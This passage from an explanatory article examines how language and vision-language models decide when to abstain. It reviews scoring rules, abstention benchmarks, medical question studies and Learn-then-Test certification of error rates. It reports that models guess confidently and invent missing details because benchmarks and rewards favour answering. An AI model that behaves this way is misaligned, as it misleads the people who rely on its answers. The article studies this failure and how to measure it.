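Molmo-7B (top left) and Qwen2.5-VL-72B (bottom right) differ by 34 points in selective accuracy. Higher base accuracy alone adds about 13 points, and better confidence ranking alone adds about 21. A developer who knew Molmo's base accuracy but assumed it ranked answers as well as Qwen would expect a selective accuracy of 61% and get 40%.

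The same mistake is possible within one model. If a hospital measures the share captured on all its images together and applies it to tissue slides, it will probably overestimate how reliable the released answers are, because the model is both less accurate and worse at ranking on those slides. Because of the exceptions, measuring accuracy can't replace measuring ranking either. Measuring both requires labelled cases of the kind the system will handle.

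## How well do language models decide for themselves when not to answer?

The estimators in the previous section score a finished answer, which is released only if its score passes a threshold set outside the model. A language model can also make that decision itself by replying "I don't know". This needs no access to token probabilities, no extra queries and no labelled cases for setting a threshold.

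Letting the model decide when to abstain also gives the user less control. A user can move an external threshold along the accuracy-coverage curve, but a model that abstains on its own has only one coverage and one selective accuracy for a given prompt. The withheld answers are also hidden, so we can't measure the base accuracy p without asking the questions again and requiring an answer. Without p, we can't compute the hindsight ceiling or the share of it that the model captures.

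### When a guess pays

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs k points and "I don't know" earns nothing. Compared with a right answer, abstaining then loses one point and an error loses 1 + k. By Chow's rule, answering pays only when the probability q of being right satisfies

q > 1 − 1/(1 + k) = k/(1 + k)

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Answering pays above a confidence of |
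|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 19 | 95% |

The first row is plain accuracy scoring, where any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. A model that has no idea of someone's birthday still gains an average of 1/365 of a point by guessing a date.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this to explain why language models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. Their argument starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to reproduce the patterns of a huge body of text. Those patterns help it spell correctly, but it can't use them to work out an arbitrary fact such as someone's birthday. They prove that, for arbitrary facts, a well-calibrated pretrained model has an error rate of roughly at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear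 only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage it. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine give no credit for abstaining, so on those nine a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. They propose stating a penalty for mistakes in the instructions of existing benchmarks. The model would be instructed to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. (For t = 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), keeps the central claim that accuracy-based evaluation rewards unwarranted guessing.

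The mathematics of the scoring rule is hard to dispute, but it shows only what would maximise a benchmark score, not that benchmark scores caused any particular model to guess. Developers can train a model with a reward that differs from the score used to rank it on a leaderboard.

A more serious objection is that the rule assumes the model can estimate q accurately. Some of the confidence scores in the previous section ranked right answers above wrong ones barely better than chance. A model relying on such scores could follow the instruction to answer only above 90% confidence and still abstain on the wrong questions. A penalty can make a model abstain more often, but it cannot by itself help the model distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

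### OpenAI's comparison of two models

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, illustrates the argument with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Graders mark each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The last two columns are calculated from the published shares.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
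|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 48% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% | 24% |

Under plain accuracy scoring, o4-mini scores two points higher than the other model, but it scores lower once the penalty for each error exceeds about 0.04 points. With a penalty of one point, o4-mini scores −51 per hundred questions and the other model scores −4, so both do worse than a program that always abstains and scores zero.

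The newer model's selective accuracy is nearly twice as high, but abstention may not explain the whole difference, because the two models had different training and may know different facts. To isolate the effect of abstention, we would need to know how often GPT-5-thinking-mini is right when it has to answer every question. That figure could in principle be anywhere from 22%, if every withheld answer would have been wrong, to 74%, if every one would have been right.

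| If its base accuracy were | Hindsight ceiling at 48% coverage | Share captured (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 50% | 84% |
| 30% | 63% | 49% |
| 40% | 83% | 13% |

The published figures are consistent with the model being either excellent or much weaker at choosing when to abstain, depending on its base accuracy. If that accuracy matched o4-mini's 24%, the model withheld 50 of its 76 wrong answers per hundred questions and only two right ones. If it was 40%, the model withheld 18 right answers per hundred questions, and abstaining raised its accuracy on the questions it did answer by only six points.

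### Current models on factual questions

Independent tests now report abstention separately. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a benchmark meant to measure both factual recall and abstention when a model lacks the knowledge. Its developer, Artificial Analysis (2025), gives one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer (a penalty of k = 1) and gives none for an abstention. The benchmark has about 6,000 questions in areas including health, law, business and software engineering.

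The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero when the benchmark appeared in November 2025. The best scored 13 on a scale from −100 to 100. The top score was 33 by April 2026 and 44 by September. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 edition without the questions that had become too easy, puts Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54.

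The net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Artificial Analysis also publishes a *hallucination rate*, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct. Any two of accuracy, net score and hallucination rate are enough to calculate the rest, and the table gives the results, rounded to whole percentages. Its last row comes from Artificial Analysis' April results on the older questions.

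| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly answered | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh), April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 61% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the new edition, but about a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon gave fewer right answers and far fewer wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point, Fable scores higher when the penalty per error is below about half a point, and Carbon scores higher when it is above that. At a penalty of nine points, which corresponds to a 90% target, Carbon would score about 17 points per hundred questions and Fable would score −130. At 19 points, both would have negative scores, because a model's total is positive only if its selective accuracy (the share of its answers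 that are right) exceeds k/(1 + k), where k is the penalty, and neither model reaches the required 95%.

Carbon's base accuracy is unknown, but the uncertainty matters less than it did for OpenAI's model. If Carbon would get 68% right when forced to answer every question, the same share that Fable currently gets right, its abstention captures about 77% of the gain possible with perfect hindsight at the same coverage. If Carbon would get 75% right, its abstention still captures 71% of the possible gain. The best current models can therefore abstain well on questions of this kind.

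The hallucination rate alone is a poor guide to reliability. A model that answers everything and is right 99% of the time has a rate of 100%, because none of its failures is an abstention, while a model that declines every question has a rate of 0%. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' results, at 1%. On the newer edition, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but its net score is not among the top three, which implies that it answered at most about half the questions.

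*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* has the same limitation in a scientific setting. Its test gave 57 models the names of 200 invented bacteria and explicitly allowed "NA" for unknown species. Models still classified between 0.5% (GPT-5-nano) and 92% (Llama-3.2-3B) of the invented species. But a program that always replied "NA" would get a perfect score, so the test needs a companion test on real species to show whether a model recognizes which species it doesn't know or just tends to answer "NA".

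### Questions that have no answer

Factual tests such as these use questions that have a right answer. Real users also ask questions that nobody could answer as asked, such as how much medicine to give a dog when the dose is prescribed per kilogram and the owner hasn't mentioned the dog's weight. The base model cannot be right on such questions, so abstention is the only way to avoid an error.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable and a model gets 810 of the other 900 right. If it answers everything, its accuracy is 81%. Without losing any right answers, it can raise its selective accuracy to 85% by abstaining on half of the unanswerable questions, or to 90% by abstaining on all of them.

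*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions lacked essential details, while others rested on a false premise, asked for an opinion as if it were a fact or concerned events after the model's training. The main measure was *abstention recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. Another language model judged whether each response counted as abstaining, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

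Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference to recall on average.

Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, s1.1-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 built on Llama, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models' abstention recall was 24% lower on average, and it fell even on mathematics and science questions, which such training targets. The models often made up details missing from a question and then solved the completed problem. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens increased its accuracy, but its abstention recall fell on one set of mathematics problems and did not improve on another.

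The evidence on reasoning is mixed. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that two early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, declined to answer more often than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The type of question may explain why the findings differ. SimpleQA tests recall of facts, and longer reasoning may help a model detect that it doesn't remember one. With an incomplete mathematics problem, the model has to detect that the question is missing information, and training on problems that always have a solution gives it no practice at that.

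Kirichenko and colleagues' results give mixed support to their conclusion that models are fundamentally unable to reason about uncertainty, which would be a strong objection to the view that better scoring is enough. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised abstention recall for both ordinary and reasoning models, without much increase in needless abstention. A general prompt adds no information about any particular question, so the models must have had some ability to recognise unanswerable questions that they weren't using. The reasoning models also expressed more uncertainty in their intermediate text than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain.

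At least part of the failure, then, comes from how models turn uncertainty into a reply, and different incentives could change that. But recall on MediQ was near zero, so a signal of uncertainty may not always be there. The newest models in this benchmark date from early 2025, so its absolute scores are weak evidence about current models.

### Medical questions with an option to abstain

In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), Machcha, Yerra and colleagues built the medical benchmark MedAbstain from 1,007 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank. Each question came in four versions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one from which GPT-4.1-mini had deleted the most informative clue, and one with both changes.

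The study measured uncertainty by the size of a *prediction set*, a list of answers built to include the right one 90% of the time, with a longer list meaning more uncertainty. Adding the option to abstain lengthened the lists more than deleting the clue did, and making both changes lengthened them most. Accuracy stayed about the same with only the option added and fell slightly with both changes.

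Machcha and colleagues conclude that offering an option to abstain increases safe abstention far more than removing information does. Part of this difference follows from the design, because a model without the option cannot abstain however many clues are missing. An extra option also takes some probability from the others, which can lengthen the list even if the model knows just as much. A fairer comparison is between the two versions that include the option. A good model should abstain more often when the clue is gone, and the models did, but not nearly enough.

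To measure the shortfall, annotators looked at 49 altered questions and judged whether a clinician would hold back. They thought so in 38 cases.

| Annotators' judgement | Questions | Model abstained | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should abstain | 38 | 5 | 13% |
| Could answer | 11 | 2 | 18% |

The models, all from the Qwen family, abstained in only 13% of the cases that called for it (interval roughly 6% to 27%). Five of their seven abstentions (71%) were appropriate, from which Machcha and colleagues conclude that the models rarely abstained unnecessarily. Because 78% of all the questions called for abstention, abstaining on seven at random would have done about as well. Seven abstentions are too few to prove that the models chose at random, but they offer no evidence that the models could tell which questions called for abstention.

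Neither larger models nor more elaborate prompts helped much. Showing four worked examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning barely changed the abstention rate. Switching on the "thinking" mode of Qwen models slightly reduced abstention on both sets of questions, which agrees with the *AbstentionBench* result.

The wording of the option to abstain can matter a great deal. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on three medical benchmarks, the hardest of which uses real clinical cases published by the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. In one experiment, the choices were three wrong answers and an option to abstain, which replaced the correct answer.

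| Wording of the option | GPT-5.2's abstention rate on the clinical cases |
|---|---|
| "None of the Above" | just over 50% |
| "I don't know" | 25% |
| "I need assistance" | 20% |

Choosing at random among the four options would mean abstaining 25% of the time, so GPT-5.2 did no better than chance with the wording "I don't know". The right decision was the same under all three wordings. A hospital that measured abstention with one wording could badly misjudge how the model would behave with another.

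Guo and colleagues also found that adding "I don't know" to the choices could make models pick wrong answers more often. They report that the gap between accuracy when the right answer is present and abstention when it is absent grows with model size. The gap can grow because accuracy improves while abstention stays the same, so larger models don't necessarily abstain less. Step-by-step reasoning raised abstention by an average of 2.4 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, a little more than in MedAbstain.

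### Training a model to abstain

A developer can train a model to abstain. One simple method is to ask the model questions with known answers, collect those it gets wrong, and fine-tune it to reply "I don't know" to them. Another is reinforcement learning with the scoring rule as the reward, so that the model gains a point for a right answer, loses k for a wrong one and gets nothing for abstaining. If the training works and the model can estimate its chance of being right, it will learn to answer only when that chance is above k/(1 + k). To get a different threshold, the developer has to retrain the model or include the penalty in its prompts during training.

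Ordinary training often uses a reward with no penalty for errors. Kirichenko and colleagues followed Tülu 3, an openly documented series of models, through its stages of training. Abstention mostly improved while the model learned from example responses and then from preference data, which mark one response as better than another, although it got worse on questions with missing context. It then declined in the last stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers. This is better evidence for the incentive argument than a comparison of finished models, because it tracks one model before and after a change of reward. However, the last stage also used different training questions, so the reward may not be the only cause of the decline.

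Training changes a model's answers as well as how often it abstains. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and Astra's accuracy was four points higher. Abstaining more often cannot add right answers, so the rise in accuracy must come from better answers to some questions. If we assume for illustration that accuracy rose from 56% to 60%, selective accuracy rose from 58% to 75% and coverage fell from 96% to 80%. With Sol's accuracy and Astra's hallucination rate, selective accuracy would have been 71%, so abstention does not explain the whole 17-point gain.

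A developer who trains a model to abstain has to measure p again afterwards. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right before training, and after training it answers half of them and gets 80% of those right.

| Base accuracy after training | Gain from abstention | Share captured (accuracy) | Right answers withheld, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 points | 60% | 10 |
| 60% | 20 points | 50% | 20 |
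| 70% | 10 points | 33% | 30 |

In the last row, half of the 20-point improvement comes from better answers, and the model is rather poor at choosing which questions to answer. In the first row it chooses better, but the training has damaged its knowledge. The damage is hidden while the model abstains, but it matters if a clinician later asks for the model's best guess on a deferred case. Coverage and selective accuracy are the same in every row, so only a forced-answer test can distinguish these outcomes.

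The instructions that Kalai and colleagues propose could serve as such a test. At t = 0 the prompt calls for a best guess on every question, which gives an estimate of p. Repeating the questions at t = 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 gives further points on the accuracy-coverage curve, much as moving an outside threshold would. The developer has to check that the answers stay the same across prompts, because a heavy penalty in the prompt may also change the model's answers. Running all four prompts before and after training shows how much of an improvement comes from better answers and how much from better choices about which ones to give.

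## How many answers can be accepted under a guaranteed error rate?

An accuracy-coverage curve describes cases that have already been graded, but a hospital that wants to release answers without review needs to know the error rate on future cases. It could grade a sample of its own cases and choose the lowest confidence threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted answers in that sample within its tolerance. With such a *plug-in* threshold, the error rate on future cases often exceeds the tolerance.

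Suppose the tolerance is 20% and the true selective risk at some threshold is 22%. If the sample has 100 answers above that threshold, there is more than a one-in-three chance that 20 or fewer are wrong and the threshold looks safe. Developers also try many thresholds and keep the one with the most coverage among those that look safe, so they are more likely to choose one where the sample happened to contain fewer errors than the true risk would predict.

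*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) measured how often this happens with models that answer questions about medical images. With plug-in thresholds, the error rate on new questions exceeded a 20% tolerance in 409 of 778 tests (53%) and a 10% tolerance in 350 of 514 (68%). The tests reuse the same questions and models, so they are not independent. Many breaches were modest. With the 20% tolerance, error rates in the runs with the most labels all stayed below 28%.

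### Learn-then-Test, step by step

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. The developer first lists N candidate thresholds without looking at which answers are correct. For each candidate, the developer counts the accepted answers n and the errors k among them in a labelled sample, and computes an upper confidence bound U on the true risk. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) bound is the value of U that solves

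Pr(Binomial(n, U) ≤ k) = δ/N

If the true risk were U, a sample with so few errors would occur with probability only δ/N, where δ is the accepted chance of a false guarantee, often 5%. Dividing δ by N is the *Bonferroni correction*, which is needed because each of the N tests could give a false guarantee. Every threshold whose bound U is at most α passes, and the developer uses the lowest of them.

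The table shows an invented sample of 500 labelled cases with five candidate thresholds and a 20% tolerance. Dividing δ = 5% equally among the five tests gives each a 1% chance of error.

| Accepted answers | Errors | Observed risk | Upper bound | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 6% | 19% | yes |
| 100 | 9 | 9% | 18% | yes |
| 200 | 24 | 12% | 18% | yes |
| 300 | 51 | 17% | 23% | no |
| 400 | 80 | 20% | 25% | no |

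The plug-in rule would select the last threshold, at which the model answers 80% of cases. Learn-then-Test selects the third, at which the model answers 40%, the *certified coverage*. With probability at least 95%, every threshold that passes has a true risk within the tolerance, so the developer can choose any of them, even based on the same sample.

The correction makes each test stricter as the number of candidate thresholds grows. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe *fixed-sequence testing*, which starts at the strictest threshold, gives every test the full 5% and stops at the first failure. In the table, this would lower the fourth bound from 23% to 21%, which is still too high. However, a few errors near the top of the confidence ranking can end the search before it reaches a threshold that would have passed.

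An earlier method (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses a binary search instead. For n labelled cases, the search tests at most log₂ n thresholds, rounded up, and divides δ by that number, according to *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to identifying molecules from mass spectra. With 1,000 labelled cases, the search tests at most ten thresholds.

### The cost in labels

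The cheapest possible guarantee comes from a sample without any errors. If the true risk were α, n accepted answers would all be correct with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. For one fixed threshold, this probability must be at most δ, so

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

With a 5% tolerance and 95% confidence, this gives 58.4, so 59 accepted answers without an error are enough and 58 are not.

| Error tolerance | Flawless answers needed, one threshold | With 100 candidate thresholds |
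|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 35 |
| 10% | 29 | 73 |
| 5% | 59 | 149 |
| 1% | 299 | 757 |

A sample with more errors needs more accepted answers to support the guarantee. At a 5% tolerance with one threshold, it needs 93 accepted answers if one is wrong and 208 if five are. Withheld answers don't count towards these totals, so if the system answers only 10% of cases, the hospital has to label about 590 cases to get 59 accepted ones.

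*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) shows that a small sample can guarantee little. Shen tested eleven open models with up to 14 billion parameters on two multiple-choice benchmarks, using the models' stated confidence and 200 labelled questions per benchmark. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and benchmark could be certified to keep the error rate on accepted answers within 20%, and none could be certified at 10%.

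Gemma3-12B correctly answered 89.2% of the school science questions in one benchmark. It could have answered every question and stayed within the 20% error tolerance, even with a poor confidence score, but it was not certified. Qwen2.5-14B had an error rate of 8.2% on the same questions and was not certified at a 10% tolerance. Certifying an observed error rate that close to the limit would take roughly 800 labelled questions, even for a single fixed threshold.

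The choice of bound can matter too. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compared three general-purpose bounds on tasks such as extracting names from text. Across 716 configurations, the loosest bound gave 51 certificates at strict tolerances and the tightest gave 80. These bounds also handle partly correct answers, for which the exact binomial formula doesn't apply.

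### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if labelled and future cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, as if the labelled cases had been picked at random from the whole set. Angelopoulos and colleagues make the slightly stronger assumption that the cases are independent draws from one distribution. A new scanner or a different mix of patients can break either assumption, and the hospital then has to label new cases and certify again.

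*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) states that guarantees of this kind hold regardless of the model's quality. A poor model will usually fail every test, so no threshold is certified.

The 95% is the chance that the procedure avoids issuing a false certificate, not the chance that an issued certificate is true. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an extreme example with a 20% tolerance, a true risk of 40% and a single threshold. If all 20 graded answers are correct, the upper bound on the risk is 13.9%, so the threshold passes. This happens in only about one in 27,000 such samples, but every certificate issued this way is false. A developer who tests hundreds of models whose risk is this far above the tolerance, and reports only those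 that pass, should therefore expect more than 5% of the reported certificates to be wrong.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) studies a weaker guarantee, in which the error rate stays within a limit on average over possible labelled samples. The threshold one hospital gets from its own sample could therefore produce an error rate above the limit, if other samples would have given safer thresholds. Both guarantees cover the average error rate over accepted answers, not the probability that a particular patient's answer is right.

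### Certificates for medical image questions

Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi used Learn-then-Test to find out how many answers a hospital could accept with a given number of local labels. They tested nine confidence estimators on five open-weight, general-purpose vision-language models. The estimators were two token-probability scores, three prompting methods and four probes trained on questions about everyday photographs.

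The questions came from three benchmarks. SLAKE has 2,094 questions about X-rays, CT and MRI scans; GMAI-MMBench has 21,748 multiple-choice questions from more than 40 clinical tasks; and PATH-VQA has 6,111 questions about pathology images. The researchers set aside half of each benchmark as a pool of local labels and measured coverage on the other half. They tested 100 candidate thresholds at a time, with 95% confidence overall and at least 30 accepted answers for each.

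GPT-5 mini graded the answers. It agreed with a non-expert annotator on 96.5% of a sample of free-text answers, and in six of the seven disagreements it rejected an answer that the annotator accepted. This strictness makes the certificates slightly too cautious, although no clinician checked the grades.

Without labels, a hospital can only pick a fixed threshold. Two of the probes were tested with a threshold of 0.8. In 12 of the 28 cases where the probe accepted any answers, more than 20% of those answers were wrong, and in the worst case 72% were.

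The hospital can use all its labels to certify a threshold for an existing score, or it can use half to train a new probe on local questions and half to certify that probe's threshold. Neither option changes the base model's answers. The next table gives the results for a single threshold used across all five models, with a 20% tolerance and the largest label budgets (1,000 questions for SLAKE and 2,500 for each of the others). The adapted probe is BICR, which learns partly from blank images.

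| Benchmark | Average base accuracy | Hindsight ceiling on coverage | Best threshold-only score | Adapted BICR | Share captured by adapted BICR (coverage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | 60.9% | 76% | 11.3% | 37.6% | 49% |
| GMAI-MMBench | 47.2% | 59% | 5.0% | 9.3% | 16% |
| PATH-VQA | 39.5% | 49% | 0% | 11.4% | 23% |

The ceiling, p/0.8, and the share captured are calculated from the reported accuracy and certified coverage. Kotte derives the same limit, expressed as the minimum share of cases to withhold. The comparison is approximate here because the pooled guarantee averages the error rate over questions. Five wrong answers to one question count as one failed question, so a hindsight selector could slightly exceed p/0.8.

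At a 10% tolerance, the same comparisons produced no pooled certificate in any of 77 settings, although the ceilings are still 68%, 52% and 44%. At 5%, none of 462 settings, including those for single models, produced a certificate.

The certified thresholds were much more reliable than the plug-in ones. For single models, the error rate exceeded the 20% tolerance in one of 210 tests, where it was 20.3%. It stayed within the tolerance for all 54 pooled certificates.

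### Results for single models

A pooled threshold applies to models whose accuracy ranges from 31% to 72%, but a hospital would normally certify only the model it uses. The three most accurate models on SLAKE did far better when each had its own threshold. The table again uses BICR, 1,000 labelled questions and a 20% tolerance.

| Model | Base accuracy | Hindsight ceiling on coverage | Threshold only | Adapted probe | Share captured by adapted probe (coverage) |
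|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 72.3% | 90% | 30.5% | 70.0% | 77% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.4% | 86% | 54.1% | 64.9% | 76% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 64.6% | 81% | 38.2% | 52.3% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 51.8% | 65% | 4.4% | 12.4% | 19% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 47.5% | 59% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The gap between the first and last rows is much larger than the difference in accuracy would suggest. LLaVA-NeXT-13B gave enough correct answers to cover 59% of questions at this tolerance, but it received no certificate. Low accuracy alone doesn't explain this, because Qwen3-VL-8B was right on only 46.8% of PATH-VQA questions, and adapting BICR with 2,500 labels still certified 28.9% of its answers.

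Some single models also received certificates at a 10% error tolerance, mostly on SLAKE. After adaptation, InternVL3.5-14B accepted 26.9% of answers, about a third of its 80% ceiling, but at least one of the five random draws of labels produced no certificate.

### Weak ranking or too few labels?

Certified coverage can fall short of the ceiling because the score ranks answers badly or because the sample is too small to prove that a good threshold is safe. The plug-in threshold helps separate these causes because its coverage is roughly what the same score could reach at the tolerance with unlimited labels. The drop from the ceiling to plug-in coverage therefore comes from ranking, and any further drop to certified coverage comes from having too few labels to certify the threshold.

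The table applies this to BICR before adaptation, using every label in the pool to set the threshold. The pools contained 1,047 questions for SLAKE, 10,878 for GMAI-MMBench and 3,055 for PATH-VQA.

| Model and benchmark | Hindsight ceiling | Plug-in coverage | Certified coverage | Lost to ranking (points) | Lost to certification (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, SLAKE | 85.5% | 68.2% | 53.8% | 17.3 | 14.4 |
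| InternVL3.5-14B, SLAKE | 90.4% | 54.7% | 32.2% | 35.7 | 22.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B, SLAKE | 59.4% | 3.6% | 0% | 55.8 | 3.6 |
| InternVL3.5-14B, GMAI-MMBench | 76.1% | 22.0% | 14.2% | 54.1 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, PATH-VQA | 58.5% | 15.0% | 0% | 43.5 | 15.0 |

Ranking accounts for the larger loss in every row. Even with unlimited labels, this score could cover only about 4% of questions for LLaVA-NeXT-13B. The ranking column also includes errors that no score could have foreseen, because the table starts from the hindsight ceiling. With some plug-in thresholds, the error rate on the test questions slightly exceeded the tolerance, so the table slightly understates the ranking loss.

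The two losses also affect each other. If the error rate among the answers a score ranks as most confident is well below the tolerance, a modest labeled sample can certify a threshold there. If it is only just below the 20% tolerance, as it may be for Qwen3-VL-8B on PATH-VQA, the upper bound on the error rate stays above 20% even with thousands of labels.

Training a new probe addresses the loss from poor ranking. On SLAKE, the adapted probe certified 70.0% of InternVL3.5-14B's answers. The original score reached only 54.7% even without a guarantee, so extra labels for setting its threshold would probably not have matched the new probe.

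However, adaptation uses labels that would otherwise go to certification, which matters most when labels are scarce and the original score is already good. With 500 labelled SLAKE questions, Khanmohammadi and colleagues certified 48.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers using the original BICR score and only 5.1% after adapting it. With 100 questions, adaptation leaves 50 for certification. To certify a 20% tolerance, the bound used for single models needs at least 39 accepted answers, almost four fifths of those 50, even if none is wrong. No adapted probe was certified with 100 questions.

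That bound is somewhat stricter than necessary. For right-or-wrong answers, it equals the exact binomial bound with the allowed chance of error further divided by e (about 2.7). The exact bound would require 35 flawless answers instead of 39 at a 20% tolerance, and 149 instead of 168 at 5%. It might have produced slightly larger certificates for single models.

A threshold with an observed error rate below 5% can still fail certification at a 5% limit if there are too few labelled questions. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered only the SLAKE questions with a BICR score of at least 0.8, it covered 15.4% of them with an error rate of 2.5%. To certify a 5% limit at that observed rate, the study's method would need roughly 850 accepted answers, and therefore about 5,500 labelled questions, but the SLAKE pool has only 1,047.

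Part of the pooled shortfall also arises because a score of 0.8 can correspond to different accuracy for different models. Using half the SLAKE labels to recalibrate each model's BICR score separately raised pooled certified coverage from 6.8% to 15.0%. Recalibration would not help a single model in this way, because it leaves the ranking of that model's answers unchanged.

### Why correlated answers inflate the guarantee

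In the pooled comparison, all five models answer each question, and a hard question tends to defeat several of them at once. Five answers to one question therefore provide less evidence than answers to five different questions. A common approximation is that n answers in groups of m, with a correlation ρ between errors in the same group, are worth

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent answers. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the 5,235 answers in the SLAKE pool would be worth 1,745. A method that counts all 5,235 as independent computes an upper bound that is too close to the observed error rate, and thresholds pass that should fail.

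Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested this with the unadapted BICR score and the full SLAKE pool. Certified coverage was 26.9% when they treated every answer as independent and 6.0% when they treated each question as one unit. On the test questions, the threshold from the first method had a question-averaged risk of 20.9%, just above the tolerance, while the threshold from the second had a risk of 9.1%.

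Questions about the same image are also related. SLAKE's 2,094 questions concern only 180 images, and every image appears in both the labelled pool and the test half. The guarantee therefore covers new questions about familiar images, whereas a hospital will mostly see new images. Treating each image as one unit lowered adapted BICR's certified coverage on SLAKE from 37.6% to 30.6%, which is about 40% of the ceiling, and no unadapted score received a certificate. Coverage on the other two benchmarks changed by at most 0.4 points.

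### What the adapted probe learns

A probe could improve its ranking by learning which kinds of question a model usually gets right, without learning anything about the image. To test this, Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the wording of each question and its benchmark category. The classifier had no access to the image, the answer or the model's internal states.

| Score | AUROC, SLAKE | Certified, SLAKE | AUROC, PATH-VQA | Certified, PATH-VQA |
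|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BICR | 0.695 | 6.8% | 0.589 | 0% |
| Question text | 0.786 | 13.3% | 0.782 | 0% |
| Question text and original BICR | 0.813 | 29.2% | 0.795 | 1.0% |
| Adapted BICR | 0.835 | 37.6% | 0.831 | 11.4% |

The question text alone produced most of the improvement in AUROC. On PATH-VQA, combining it with the original score came within 0.04 of the adapted probe's AUROC, but certified only 1.0% of answers, compared with 11.4% for the adapted probe. A certificate depends on having a large group of confident answers with few errors, and two scores with similar AUROCs can differ greatly in how well they identify such a group. For InternalInspector, the other adapted probe, the combination certified 24.1% of answers on SLAKE, compared with 18.4% for adaptation.

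The base models used the images, since replacing each one with a blank image removed 61% of their correct answers. To test whether confidence scores reflected image use, the researchers replaced GMAI-MMBench images with unrelated photographs and looked for answers that stayed the same. Those answers were on average 1.7 points less accurate, but no trained probe gave them significantly lower confidence, even after adaptation. A certificate can still be valid in that case, because it limits the error rate whether or not the confidence score detects why an answer is wrong.

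The answers that pass the threshold may also be the less important ones. A language model sorted the question types into three levels of potential harm, and the researchers reviewed its draft. On SLAKE, the models were right on 79% of low-harm questions and 43% of high-harm ones. At a threshold chosen in hindsight to meet the 20% tolerance, 5% of the answers that the original BICR score accepted were to high-harm questions, which made up 15% of the benchmark. On GMAI-MMBench, however, the models were more accurate on high-harm tasks, such as diagnosing disease, than on low-harm ones, such as grading image quality.

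## When does abstention fail?

Selective accuracy is an average, so it can rise while the answers get worse for one group of patients, often those who are ill. It can also fall sharply when the model is used on cases that differ from those the developer used to set the threshold.

### A rare disease and a perfectly calibrated model

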